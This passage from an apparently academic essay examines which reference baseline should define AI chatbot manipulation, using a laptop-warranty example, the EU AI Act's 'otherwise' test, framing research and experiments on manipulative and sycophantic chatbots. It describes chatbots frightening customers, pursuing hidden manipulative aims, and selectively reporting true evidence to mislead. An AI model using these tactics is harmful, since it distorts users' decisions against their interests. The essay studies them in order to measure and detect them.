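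In a longer conversation, the stepwise baseline also hides influence. Suppose a chatbot frightens the customer in its first message and asks in its second, "Shall I add the warranty?" If we remove only the second message, she is still frightened and might well buy anyway. Krakovna and colleagues handle such delays by simulating what would follow each action if the agent then did nothing more, so that the earlier action is penalized. This works for a vase already on a conveyor belt, but less well if the customer buys only because she got both messages.

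Silence is also a problematic reference because a person who asks a question and gets no answer learns something from that. It therefore differs from doing nothing in Krakovna and colleagues' work, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Grice's rule is that speakers should be as informative as necessary, so listeners draw conclusions from an obvious omission. In his best-known example, a professor writes a recommendation letter for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A customer who asks how often a laptop breaks and gets no answer may likewise conclude that it breaks often.

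"No advice" can therefore mean several things, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues found with "no recommender". With invented purchase probabilities, three versions for the chatbot might look like this:

| What "no advice" means | Chance that the customer buys | Score of the frightening reply |
|---|---|---|
| She never opens the chat | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The chatbot writes, "I can't comment on how often these laptops fail" | 0.45 | 0.05 |
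| She asks a consumer group's chatbot instead | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The refusal alone raises sales by ten percentage points compared with never opening the chat, so a shop could make its other replies look harmless by comparing them with a sinister-sounding refusal.

If silence is the reference, the best comparison is a customer who never opens the chat, because she has asked nothing and can't read anything into the lack of an answer. A shop could measure this by hiding the chat window from a random half of its visitors. Comparing the two halves would give a good estimate of how much the chatbot influences people. That estimate would include the effect of correcting their mistakes, so separating corrections from pressure requires a different reference.

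### Random text

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a random recommender as a reference, and so did Farquhar and colleagues. In their simulation, a system chooses among ten types of article, and the random baseline shows each type equally often. Whatever it picks is a real article that somebody might want to read. But the baseline still influences users, because simulated users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their preferences drifted even when every recommendation was random.

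Random text has no content at all, so using it as the reference again means comparing each reply with a malfunction.

An auditor could instead draw a random true sentence about the laptop, such as "It weighs 1.4 kilograms." By Grice's reasoning, the customer would take this as an evasion, much as the reader of the professor's letter takes the remark about attendance. The auditor could also draw from replies that real shops have given to the same question. Those replies would be relevant and readable, but if the shops misled their customers, the reference would be misleading too. Drawing at random only helps if the sentences in the collection are already acceptable.

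### The typical reply

One reason to use typical replies as the reference is that an auditor can observe them without judging which replies are good. Customers also know roughly what salespeople are like and discount what they say, so one might count only unusual pressure as manipulation.

If the reference is the chatbot's own typical reply, the developer controls the standard, and the chatbot's scores average zero however it behaves. Using the typical reply across the whole trade avoids that problem, but that reply may not be acceptable. Suppose every shop used to give the plain facts and now gives the sales reply. The score of the frightening reply falls from +0.35 to −0.05, although neither the reply nor its effect on customers has changed.

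The response model describes what customers do after reading the reply, so it already includes any discounting of sales talk. Such discounting therefore does not justify this reference. If customers discounted the sales reply completely, it would not lead 55% of them to buy a warranty that costs six times its expected benefit.

### The plainest relevant truth

If the plain facts are the reference, each of the other four replies in the warranty table gets a positive score, from 0.20 for no advice to 0.40 for the sales reply. This fits the idea that a seller who knows the failure rate should tell a customer who asks. This reference also meets the independence condition, because retraining the chatbot cannot change how often laptops break.

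But truth alone is not enough. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe someone who wants to stop you from boarding a plane and tells you about recent crashes. Every crash happened, but the list misleads you about the danger. The definition of "relevant" has to exclude such a list, and people can reasonably disagree about what else it excludes. The facts in the warranty example omit that a repair might take two weeks. If adding this fact raised the purchase probability from 0.15 to 0.22, the frightening reply's score would fall from 0.35 to 0.28.

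Some influence that goes beyond the plain facts also seems acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention graphic warnings about smoking or texting while driving. Most people learn nothing new from these warnings, yet the warnings aren't obviously manipulative. If a picture of a diseased lung persuades more people to quit than the statistics do, it gets a high score when the statistics are the reference. The score could be used only to flag messages for closer inspection, but then it would no longer define manipulation.

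A broader objection is that no way of presenting a choice is neutral, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge*. A cafeteria has to put some dish first, and people tend to take what they see first, so the manager influences them whatever the order. Default options work in a similar way. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that far more people register as organ donors when they have to opt out rather than opt in, because changing a default takes effort. In text, "5 in 100 need a repair" and "95 in 100 never need one" state the same fact, and a writer has to choose one or put one first.

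Critics of nudging accept that some arrangement is unavoidable, but they argue that this does not justify choosing one because of where it steers people. The cafeteria manager could set the order of the food at random, and a donor form could require an explicit yes or no.

An auditor can borrow the idea of drawing lots by preparing several fair wordings and averaging over them. Suppose 18% of customers buy after reading "5 in 100 need a repair" and 12% buy after "95 in 100 never need one". The average is 15%, and each wording is 3 percentage points away from it. The frightening reply, at 50%, is far above both. Thaler and Sunstein's argument therefore counts against treating any one wording as an exact zero, and against drawing conclusions from small scores. It is a much weaker defence of a reply that leads to more than twice the sales of every fair wording.

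### An honest adviser's reply

A friend who knows about laptops would do more than recite statistics. She might ask whether you could afford a sudden 300-euro bill and base her answer on your reply. An honest adviser can also use emotion where it fits, so a doctor who shows a smoker a frightening picture may be giving the reference reply. In side-effects research terms, the adviser corresponds to following the road rather than letting go of the wheel. Farquhar and colleagues similarly regard a "default trustworthy policy" as the most principled source for a baseline.

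For example, if the reference is the honest recommendation from the discussion of grouping, after which 30% of customers buy, the frightening reply scores 0.20 and the plain facts score −0.15.

However, honest advisers disagree. One might think nobody should insure a laptop, while another values peace of mind. Some are also sincerely wrong, like a shop assistant who believes most laptops break because he only meets customers with broken ones. And if "honest adviser" means someone who does not manipulate people, the definition is circular.

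We can avoid the circularity by defining the adviser with criteria that are easier to check. For instance, the adviser knows the failure rate, earns nothing from the sale, answers the question asked and gives the main reasons on both sides. A regulator could hire ten such people, record their replies and test the replies on customers. Suppose the purchase probabilities ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across the replies. The frightening reply without the facts would then score between 0.20 and 0.38, which is above the threshold of 0.10 whichever adviser the auditor picked, so the result would not depend on picking an unusually strict one.

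This seems the most promising of the utterances considered so far, though it is expensive, because each topic needs its own advisers. It also suits some questions better than others. Ten competent people are much more likely to agree on what matters in a warranty than on what to tell someone who asks whether to leave a marriage. If their replies vary widely, almost anything the AI says would fall within their range and so not count as manipulation.

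### What the customer would conclude after seeing everything relevant

The last candidate is a state of mind instead of an utterance. We compare what the customer decided after the chatbot's reply with what she would have decided if she had seen and understood everything relevant. Nobody has to find the right wording, and disagreements among honest advisers no longer matter, because the customer weighs the facts by her own values.

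*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives a definition of an informed decision that could make this precise. The person must understand the matter, have accurate information, not be manipulated, and know how the AI is influencing her. This is reasonable advice to legislators, but using it to define manipulation would be circular, because one of the conditions is that she is not manipulated. Dropping that condition leaves three that researchers could test for.

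Real people cannot take in everything relevant, though. The warranty's terms might run to twenty pages, and a customer who had to read them all might buy out of exhaustion or remember only the last page. A customer with unlimited attention would not be the boundedly rational person whose reactions the response model describes, and nobody could observe what she would do. Researchers can only approximate her, for example by giving volunteers an hour with the facts and a quiz at the end.

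A different problem arises when a bad method leads to a good result. Suppose a customer has no savings and would buy the warranty if she knew everything. The chatbot invents a story about exploding batteries, and she panics and buys the warranty. She would have made the same decision with full information, so the lie scores zero. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe a similar dispute about well-meant nudges, which some people might consider beneficial manipulation and others might consider harmful because they override deliberation.

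If we compare beliefs as well as decisions, the battery story counts as manipulation. After hearing it, the customer might put the chance of a breakdown at 60%, when an informed customer would put it at 5%. This fix only works if the manipulation leaves a false belief, which flattery might not do.

The following scores for the candidates assume that 10% of fully informed customers would buy. The adviser is the one whose reply leads 30% to buy, and the figure for random text is the 33% assumed earlier for gibberish.

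| Reference | Chance of a purchase | Fear without the facts | Fear with the facts | Plain facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical sales reply | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| No advice | 0.35 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Random text | 0.33 | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.18 |
| Honest adviser | 0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Plain facts | 0.15 | +0.35 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Fully informed customer | 0.10 | +0.40 | +0.30 | +0.05 |

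The frightening reply without the facts counts as manipulation under every reference except the typical sales reply. The choice of reference matters more for the reply that combines fear with the facts, which falls below the 0.10 threshold when the reference is silence and far above it when the reference is the plain facts.

### Training a system without the right reference

A developer who wants to prevent manipulation may not need to choose a reference utterance. Farquhar and colleagues use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world where the right outcome is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. They train the system so that it gains nothing by changing those beliefs, without trying to define good ones.

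To do this, they calculate how the delicate state would have developed under a default action. They then work out the reward for each possible action as if the delicate state had developed that way, whatever the action really does to it.

Their simplest example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent could push that person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state. If the calculation holds that position fixed, pushing the person never opens the short path, so the agent takes the long one.

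For the warranty, the delicate state could be how likely and how costly the customer thinks a breakdown is. Suppose the chatbot earns a reward for each sale, and its replies affect sales only through that belief. If the default is the plain facts, the calculation treats every reply as if it left the customer with an accurate belief, so each reply earns 0.15. If the default is the sales reply, each earns 0.55. In both cases the frightening reply earns no more than the others, so the chatbot has no incentive to frighten the customer. The sales reply therefore works as a default for removing the incentive, even though it would be indefensible as a standard for judging replies.

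The recommender simulation gives this some support. Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines: the random recommender, an assumption that each user's preference for their favourite topic strengthens slightly at each step, and the user's initial preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random recommender slowing it slightly more than the others, and none meaningfully reduced accuracy.

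However, removing an incentive does not remove the behaviour. Preferences kept drifting in the simulation because users liked whatever they saw more of. A language model that has learned to write from sales copy might go on frightening customers even without an incentive to do so. To find out whether it does, somebody has to judge its replies, which again requires a reference.

### The legal version: a decision not "otherwise" taken

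The European Union has written a comparison of this kind into law. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, and point (a) of its first paragraph concerns manipulation. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the law firm last updated on July 30, 2026, the prohibition applies when

- an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
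- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this causes them to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken";
- the result is significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to be.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July 2026, but its additions concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. The new prohibitions apply from December 2, 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Article 5's test for manipulation still contains the word "otherwise" and does not specify the alternative.

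The choice of reference could decide a case. Of every hundred customers who get the frightening reply, fifty buy the warranty. Assume that the reply puts off nobody who would have bought without it. If "otherwise" means no advice, 35 of the fifty would have bought anyway, so the chatbot probably did not change any particular buyer's decision. If it means the plain facts, only 15 would have bought anyway, so the chatbot probably did change any particular buyer's decision. If it means the typical sales reply, all fifty might have bought anyway.

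The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the prohibitions. They are not binding, and *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the person's different decision must result from their impaired ability to make an informed one. This suggests comparing the customer's decision with an informed decision, which would favour using the plain facts or a fully informed customer as the reference, rather than silence.

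The reference can be vaguer in court than in a formal definition, because the comparison is only one part of the legal test. An honest reply that changes many decisions is lawful under point (a), since it uses no prohibited technique. The word "otherwise" is there to establish that the technique caused the decision, and someone has to identify the technique by other means. The law therefore avoids treating good advice as manipulation, but it does so by presupposing much of what an action-based definition is meant to supply.

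The requirement of significant harm would probably exclude the warranty in any case. Arthur Cox reports that the guidelines count financial harm, but a customer who buys loses only 75 euros on average. The Act also covers harm to groups, and the size of that harm depends on the reference. The frightening reply would cost a million customers about 11 million euros more than no advice would, and about 26 million more than the plain facts would.

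Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots, even though it covers harms that build up over time. Krook worries that weeks or months of seemingly insignificant conversations can lead people, especially those with a mental illness, to do things they otherwise would not. The side-effect baselines show why this is hard to prove. If each of fifty messages raises the chance of a harmful act by one percentage point, comparing any message with silence at that moment gives a score of 0.01, while comparing the whole relationship with never having met the chatbot gives 0.50.

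### Control conditions as references

Experimenters have to choose a reference, because they have to show their control group something. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035people in the United States and Britain to talk with a chatbot about an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

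The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In four of the six conditions it had a hidden aim, which was harmful in two and prosocial in two. At each turn in these four conditions, it could choose from three manipulative tactics, such as inducing guilt or suggesting that time was running out. In the two control conditions, the researchers told it to be neutral, give balanced pros and cons and let the user decide. It had a profile of the user in only one of the control conditions.

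In the first version of the paper, Shen and colleagues report an average shift in belief of 5.83 points in the manipulative conditions and 1.44 in the controls. The two controls differed, with −0.50 points for the chatbot that had a profile and +3.45 for the one that did not. The effect of manipulation therefore depends on what one subtracts:

| Reference | Average shift | Effect of the manipulative chatbots |
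|---|---|---|
| Belief before the conversation | 0 | 5.83 |
| Both controls together | 1.44 | 4.39 |
| Neutral chatbot with a profile | −0.50 | 6.33 |
| Neutral chatbot without a profile | 3.45 | 2.38 |

The largest estimate is more than two and a half times the smallest. Some of this difference is probably noise, because individual shifts varied widely. With about 170 people in each control group, a gap of this size between the two groups would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The shift of 3.45 points was statistically significant in one test but not in another. Pooling the controls is a sensible response to that uncertainty and gives an estimate of 4.39.

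The controls resemble an honest adviser who never makes a recommendation. Two people rated a sample of 17 conversations and confirmed that the controls had no obvious hidden aim. On a 1 to 5 scale of how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, the manipulative conditions averaged 4.54 and the controls 1.42. But a balanced answer is not always honest. If a user asks about putting more money into high-risk investments, a list with as many pros as cons may make the idea look better than it is, and a manipulative chatbot that promotes it would then get too low a score.

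The same model produced the control conversations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the manipulative instructions. If GPT-4o also steers people without being told to, that steering occurs in both groups and cancels out. The static information cards that Akbulut and colleagues used would avoid this weakness. Shen and colleagues looked for uninstructed steering by testing whether the control group changed from its starting state, which makes that state the reference. This test cannot show whether a shift of 3.45 points came from steering or from people changing their minds after hearing the pros and cons.

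## Telling content apart from framing and tone

A score for a whole reply does not show which part produced it. When the frightening reply with the facts scores 0.25 against the reply with only the plain facts, the extra sales could come from something the reply said, something it hinted at or the way it sounded. If the manipulation lies only in how a reply sounds, an auditor could keep what it says the same and measure the effect of changing its tone.

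### Five changes to one sentence

A chatbot could change the sentence "5 in 100 of these laptops need a repair, which costs 300 euros" in at least five ways.

| What changes | New sentence | Facts asserted |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "50 in 100 of these laptops need a repair, which costs 300 euros." | Different, and false |
| Implicature | "Not all of these laptops need a repair, which costs 300 euros." | Fewer, all true |
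| Framing, by equivalent wording | "95 in 100 of these laptops never need a repair, which costs 300 euros." | The same |
| Framing, by selective emphasis | "A repair to one of these laptops costs 300 euros." | Fewer, all true |
| Tone | "Careful! 5 in 100 of these laptops need a repair, and it costs 300 euros!" | The same |

Content is what a sentence asserts about the world. An implicature is a conclusion that a listener draws from the speaker's choice of words, though the words do not state it. "Not all of these laptops need a repair" is true when 5% of them do, but most customers would conclude that the majority need one. Tone is the attitude or emotion that a sentence conveys, and the tone of this one is alarm.

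Framing covers two different practices. A speaker can replace a sentence with a logically equivalent one, which is true in exactly the same circumstances, or emphasise some facts by leaving out others, as the sentence about the 300-euro repair does. Only the first practice keeps the content the same. A comparison that holds content fixed can therefore test the effect of switching from "5 in 100" to "95 in 100", but it can't test the probably more effective sales technique of leaving out the failure rate.

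Recommender researchers can reorder a slate without changing the items in it, but reordering sentences can change what the text implies. "I dropped the laptop. It stopped working" suggests that the fall broke it, while "The laptop stopped working. I dropped it" suggests that it was already broken.

### The case for holding content fixed

Manipulation can be measured as the part of a reply's effect that remains when the content stays the same. The argument is that two replies with the same content give the customer the same reasons, so a customer who responds only to reasons would react to both in the same way. If real customers react differently, something other than reasons must have influenced them, and influence that works without reasons is manipulation.

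On this view, any reply with the same content can serve as the comparison, so nobody has to find a neutral utterance. In the earlier example, 18% of customers bought after "5 in 100 need a repair" and 12% after "95 in 100 never need one". By that reasoning, something other than reasons caused the difference of six percentage points, but such a comparison does not show which wording is at fault.

The argument also implies that influence through content is never manipulative. A lie about the failure rate is content, so it would score near zero when compared with other wordings of the same lie. A defender of the argument could check the facts first and apply it only to truthful replies. Even then, the argument depends on three assumptions that all have serious counterexamples: that equal content gives equal reasons, that true content cannot manipulate, and that any effect of tone bypasses reasons.

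### What a choice of wording reveals

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, dispute the assumption that two wordings with the same content give a listener the same reasons for a decision. They call two wordings information equivalent only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice of one over the other, and logically equivalent wordings often don't meet this condition.

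Their reasoning starts from the fact that nobody can put a bare fact into a customer's head. The customer learns that a speaker said "5 in 100 need a repair", and that is not equivalent to the speaker having said "95 in 100 never need one". Suppose speakers use wording *A* more often when some condition *C* holds than when it does not. If *B* is the only other wording, it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, that

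if P("*A*" | *C*) > P("*A*" | not *C*), then P(*C* | "*A*") > P(*C* | "*B*")

The listener should therefore think *C* more likely after hearing *A* than after hearing *B*, even though the two sentences state the same fact.

Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment on how speakers choose a frame. Participants rolled a black-and-white die six times and described the result. When three rolls came up black, 83% described the outcome in terms of black if the die had only one black side, but only 36% did so if it had five. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected. A listener who knows these rates and thinks both dice equally likely should put the probability of the die with one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 0.70 after a description in terms of black, and at 0.21 after a description in terms of white.

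Listeners pick up on such habits. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full cup and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then place a "half-full" or "half-empty" cup on the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had started out full. In another experiment, participants described a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both cases. They were much more likely to mention the success rate if the team was brilliant, so a listener could reasonably take that wording as a mild recommendation.

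It can be unclear what the wording reveals, though. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* (2021) examines two habits: mentioning the part that has grown and mentioning the part that is larger. If the laptop failure rate rose from 3% to 5%, the first habit would favour mentioning the failures and the second the laptops that keep working.

A recommender's ranking can convey information in the same way. A customer who sees a laptop at the top of a list may infer that the shop has found it suits people like her. Reordering the list doesn't change the items on it, but it gives her new reasons if she learns something from the order.

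### The rational speech act model

Cognitive scientists use the rational speech act model to calculate what a listener should infer from a speaker's choice of words. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, set it out in three steps, where *w* is a state of the world and *u* is an utterance:

1. A literal listener takes the utterance at face value. *L*₀(*w* | *u*) is proportional to the prior P(*w*) if *u* is true in *w*, and is zero otherwise.
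2. A speaker favours utterances that lead the literal listener to the truth, so *S*(*u* | *w*) ∝ *L*₀(*w* | *u*)^α. A larger α means that the speaker picks the most informative utterance more reliably.
3. A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice, so *L*₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ *S*(*u* | *w*) · P(*w*).

For example, suppose a customer thinks a laptop's failure rate is equally likely to be high or low. The chatbot can say "some of these laptops break", which is true either way, or "many of these laptops break", which is true only if the rate is high. Let α be 1, and suppose the chatbot says "some".

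| | Rate is high | Rate is low |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's prior belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the speaker would say "some" | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the rate were high, "many" would convey this with certainty, while "some" would leave the literal listener's belief in a high rate at 0.50. The speaker would then choose "some" only 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33 of the time, so the customer has good reason to think the rate is probably low. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) suggests separating the two kinds of meaning by comparing a listener's beliefs under the literal and pragmatic interpretations. Here, the literal content leaves the belief in a high rate at 0.50, and the implicature lowers it to 0.25.

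That separation depends on what else the speaker could have said. If the speaker had a third option, "few of these laptops break", which is true only if the rate is low, they would choose "some" a third of the time whether or not the rate is low, and the implicature would disappear. An auditor who wants to separate content from implicature therefore needs a set of alternatives before starting the comparison for manipulation.

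The result also depends on what the customer thinks the speaker wants. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes the assumption of a cooperative speaker as the model's most limiting idealisation, and adds honest and deceptive types of speaker. Barnett and colleagues instead give the speaker a second goal, which is to make the listener believe in some preferred state *w*\*:

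*S*(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp( α [ ln *L*₀(*w* | *u*) + β ln *L*₀(*w*\* | *u*) ] )

The parameter β sets how much the speaker cares about persuading. A shop that sells warranties wants customers to believe the failure rate is high. With α and β both at 1, the shop would say "some" only a fifth of the time when the rate is high, because "many" would sell more warranties. A customer who knows this and hears "some" lowers her belief in a high rate from 0.50 to 0.17, so the weak sales argument backfires.

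Barnett and colleagues tested this prediction with 723 people. Contestants in a game could see five sticks and reveal one of them to a judge, who had to decide whether the sticks were longer than five inches on average. The judge knew which answer each contestant wanted. Two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants acted as judges and saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from someone arguing for "longer", their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1. The same evidence affected people differently depending on what they expected of the speaker, so an auditor cannot attribute an effect to the words alone.

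The basic model cannot explain leakage from strictly equivalent wordings. "5 in 100 need a repair" and "95 in 100 never need one" are true in the same states, so they give the literal listener the same beliefs. The speaker is therefore indifferent between them, and the pragmatic listener learns nothing from the choice. To explain the leakage, a modeller has to add the habit that Sher and McKenzie found. Suppose speakers prefer the first wording by three to one when a laptop breaks more often than most, and the second by three to one when it breaks less often. A customer who starts with a 0.50 probability that this laptop breaks more often than most should then raise it to 0.75 after hearing the first wording, or lower it to 0.25 after hearing the second.

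### How much leakage excuses

Information leaked by the wording justifies a change of mind only if it bears on the decision. If the wording suggests that a laptop breaks more often than its rivals, the laptop may be a bad purchase, which could explain why the customer looks at a different one. But it does much less to justify buying the warranty, because once she knows the laptop's failure rate and the cost of a repair, the warranty is overpriced however often other laptops break.

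Even a customer who reasons well can be misled. Suppose the shop's chatbot says "5 in 100 need a repair" about every model because this sells warranties. Customers who assume it wasn't chosen to sell them something will conclude that each model is unusually fragile. That inference would be sound with an ordinary speaker, and the chatbot exploits it. Sher and McKenzie found that people can also choose their wording to persuade. Participants were more likely to describe the options in terms of lives saved when told to persuade someone to save 200 of 600 people for certain than when told to promote a gamble on saving everyone. The review *The Psychology of Framing* discusses whether framing effects threaten our autonomy or are a rational response, and with this chatbot they would be both.

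Leakage is only one explanation of why equivalent wordings have different effects. When people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, they tend to prefer the certain outcome if they read about lives saved and the gamble if they read about deaths. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know how much of this pattern leakage explains. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) offers a simpler account, in which people choose between descriptions and may never notice that two of them are equivalent. Someone who does not connect "90 of 100 people live" with "10 of 100 people die" can respond to them differently without inferring anything about the speaker.

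An auditor could tell these explanations apart by telling customers that a coin toss chose the wording. Customers would then have no reason to treat the wording as evidence that the laptop is unusually fragile. If the gap between 18% and 12% closed, leakage would be its likely cause. If the gap persisted, the likely cause would be something else, perhaps the customers' limited attention.

People can also notice what a wording implies and still reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which make boys the standard of comparison. They found that pragmatic inference is crucial to the effect of such sentences, but that people do not necessarily accept what they infer. A customer may therefore understand a chatbot's hint without changing her mind.

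### Misleading truths and fitting urgency

True content can mislead when the speaker chooses which facts to report. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who is unsure about a claim and a chatbot that tries to agree with her. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. A "factual" version never invents evidence, but it reports whichever piece best supports what the user just said.

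In the simulation, each item points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and towards the falsehood with probability 2/5, so an impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence 40% of the time. A chatbot that looks for misleading evidence will find at least one such item among the two 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²). A user who does not suspect any selection multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 for each misleading item she sees. Starting from 50%, she passes 99% once she has seen twelve more items for the falsehood than against it.

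Chandra and colleagues found that restricting the chatbot to true statements made such spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but did not eliminate them either. Even a perfectly rational user who knew that the chatbot was looking for evidence of a false claim should become somewhat more confident in it when the chatbot found some, because the chatbot is more likely to find evidence if the claim is true (84%) than if it is false (64%). She would multiply her odds by 1.31 instead of 1.5.

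A test that holds content fixed would miss all of this, because it only compares different wordings of the same report. The problem is which evidence the chatbot reported, so an auditor has to compare that evidence with the evidence the chatbot had available.

Tone poses the opposite difficulty, because it can have a large effect without manipulating anyone. Suppose the chatbot learns that a laptop's battery can catch fire and tells the owner to unplug it. Suppose also that 60% of owners unplug it at once after a flat message, and 90% after an urgent one with the same facts. The test would score the urgent message at 0.30, even though it is plainly the better message. The flat one may even mislead, because people expect a speaker to sound urgent about a fire, so a flat tone suggests that there is no hurry.

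The same urgency about a warranty would be manipulative, since the customer stands to lose 15 euros on average. The two cases differ in whether the tone suits the facts, so an auditor has to judge tone and content together. The auditor could ask some people to rate how urgent a message sounds and others to rate how urgent the situation is, then look for large gaps between the two ratings.

A defender of the argument might count everything a listener can reasonably infer as content. "Hurry" would then be content in both messages, true for the battery and false for the warranty. This removes the counterexamples about fire and leakage, but it also removes most of what the test was meant to find. The frightening sales reply works largely by suggesting that breakdowns are common, and on the wider definition that suggestion is content too. The test would find only influence that involves no inference,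 such as a customer's failure to notice that two descriptions are equivalent.

### Framing as a change of prior

Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, build the separation into a model. They extend Bayesian persuasion by letting the sender control two things:

- a framing *c*, chosen before the sender learns the state of the world ω;
- a signalling rule π(*s* | ω), which gives the probability of sending signal *s* in each state.

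In one paper's running example, a clothing brand chooses a slogan for a whole product line and discounts for individual products. The slogan is the framing, and the discounts are signals because shoppers can learn from past sales how a large discount relates to quality.

The framing gives the receiver a prior belief μ*c*, through a mapping that the sender cannot alter. The signal then updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

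μ*c*(ω | *s*) = μ*c*(ω) π(*s* | ω) / Σ μ*c*(ω′) π(*s* | ω′)

where the sum runs over all states ω′. Finally, the receiver takes the action with the highest expected utility. The sender's own expected utility uses the true prior μ₀, which the framing does not change.

A small change in the prior can have a large effect on the decision. Suppose 33% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor always recommends conviction for the guilty and does so half the time for the innocent. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. After a recommendation to convict, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.335) = 0.496, and acquits. If the prosecutor's style of argument raises the judge's prior from 33% to 33⅓%, the probability reaches exactly 0.5 and the judge follows every recommendation to convict, which covers about two thirds of defendants. (The paper's text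 swaps guilty and innocent when it describes the rule, but its results fit this version.)

Under an action-based definition, the score therefore depends on what we measure. It would be about 0.003 if based on the judge's prior and about 0.66 if based on convictions.

Dütting and colleagues also ask how hard it is for the sender to find the best framing. A sender could try every framing on a short list but not every possible text, so they let the sender choose directly among the beliefs that framings could produce.

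| | Framing only, with fixed signalling rule | Framing and signalling rule together |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's result after a small change in belief | Generally jumps at some beliefs | Changes gradually |
| Finding the best choice | NP-hard, even if framing can produce any belief | Approximate method in quasi-polynomial time; exact difficulty unknown |

If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, unless P = NP, which is widely conjectured to be false. Quasi-polynomial time grows somewhat faster than any such power. The approximate method also allows recommendations that are slightly worse for the receiver than the best alternative. Choosing the framing and the signalling rule together is easier because the sender can adjust the rule to suit the belief the framing produced.

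In one of the easy cases, evidence does not keep framing in check. Suppose the sender cares only about the receiver's action, like a shop that earns the same from every warranty, and framing can produce any belief. The shop's best strategy is then to use framing to give the customer a belief that leads her to buy, and to send her an uninformative signal.

### The slogan experiment

For their experiment, Dütting and colleagues invented an outdoor brand called Himalaya, which wants to sell jackets to fashion-conscious shoppers. They first gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 a slogan and product description from the real brand Patagonia and asked how such a shopper would judge the clothes. Each model assigned probabilities to four categories, including "chic and durable" and "functional and not durable". Fifty-five people compared the same categories in pairs, and the researchers calculated probabilities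 from their answers. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the human ones, and Claude's put the categories in the same order.

Both models then rewrote the text over several rounds, using feedback on the estimated belief, the brand's resulting utility and the accuracy of the claims. Claude's best slogan was "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." and GPT-5.2's was "Where style meets substance." Both scored higher than the original for this audience.

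These results are weaker evidence about people than the close match suggests. The human participants judged only the original text, while imagining themselves as the target shopper. GPT-5.2 estimated the effects of the new slogans, so nobody checked whether those slogans would influence a human reader.

The experiment also did not hold content fixed. The instructions stated that the models could leave out any fact about the brand and that doing so could help. The model that checked accuracy also accepted omissions. Patagonia's description includes the facts that the jacket is waterproof and that its finish contains no intentionally added PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. Claude's best version leaves out both and instead mentions clean lines, brunch and weekend adventures. What the paper calls framing therefore includes selective emphasis, and some of the improvement may come from leaving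 facts out.

### Adding framing to evidence

If the model's assumptions hold, it divides an effect exactly between framing and evidence. Suppose a customer thinks a laptop has a 0.30 probability of being unreliable, and the chatbot's framing raises this to 0.45. She then reads a test result that is three times as likely if the laptop is unreliable as if it is not. This likelihood ratio of 3 measures the strength of the evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds (the probability divided by one minus the probability) by 3.

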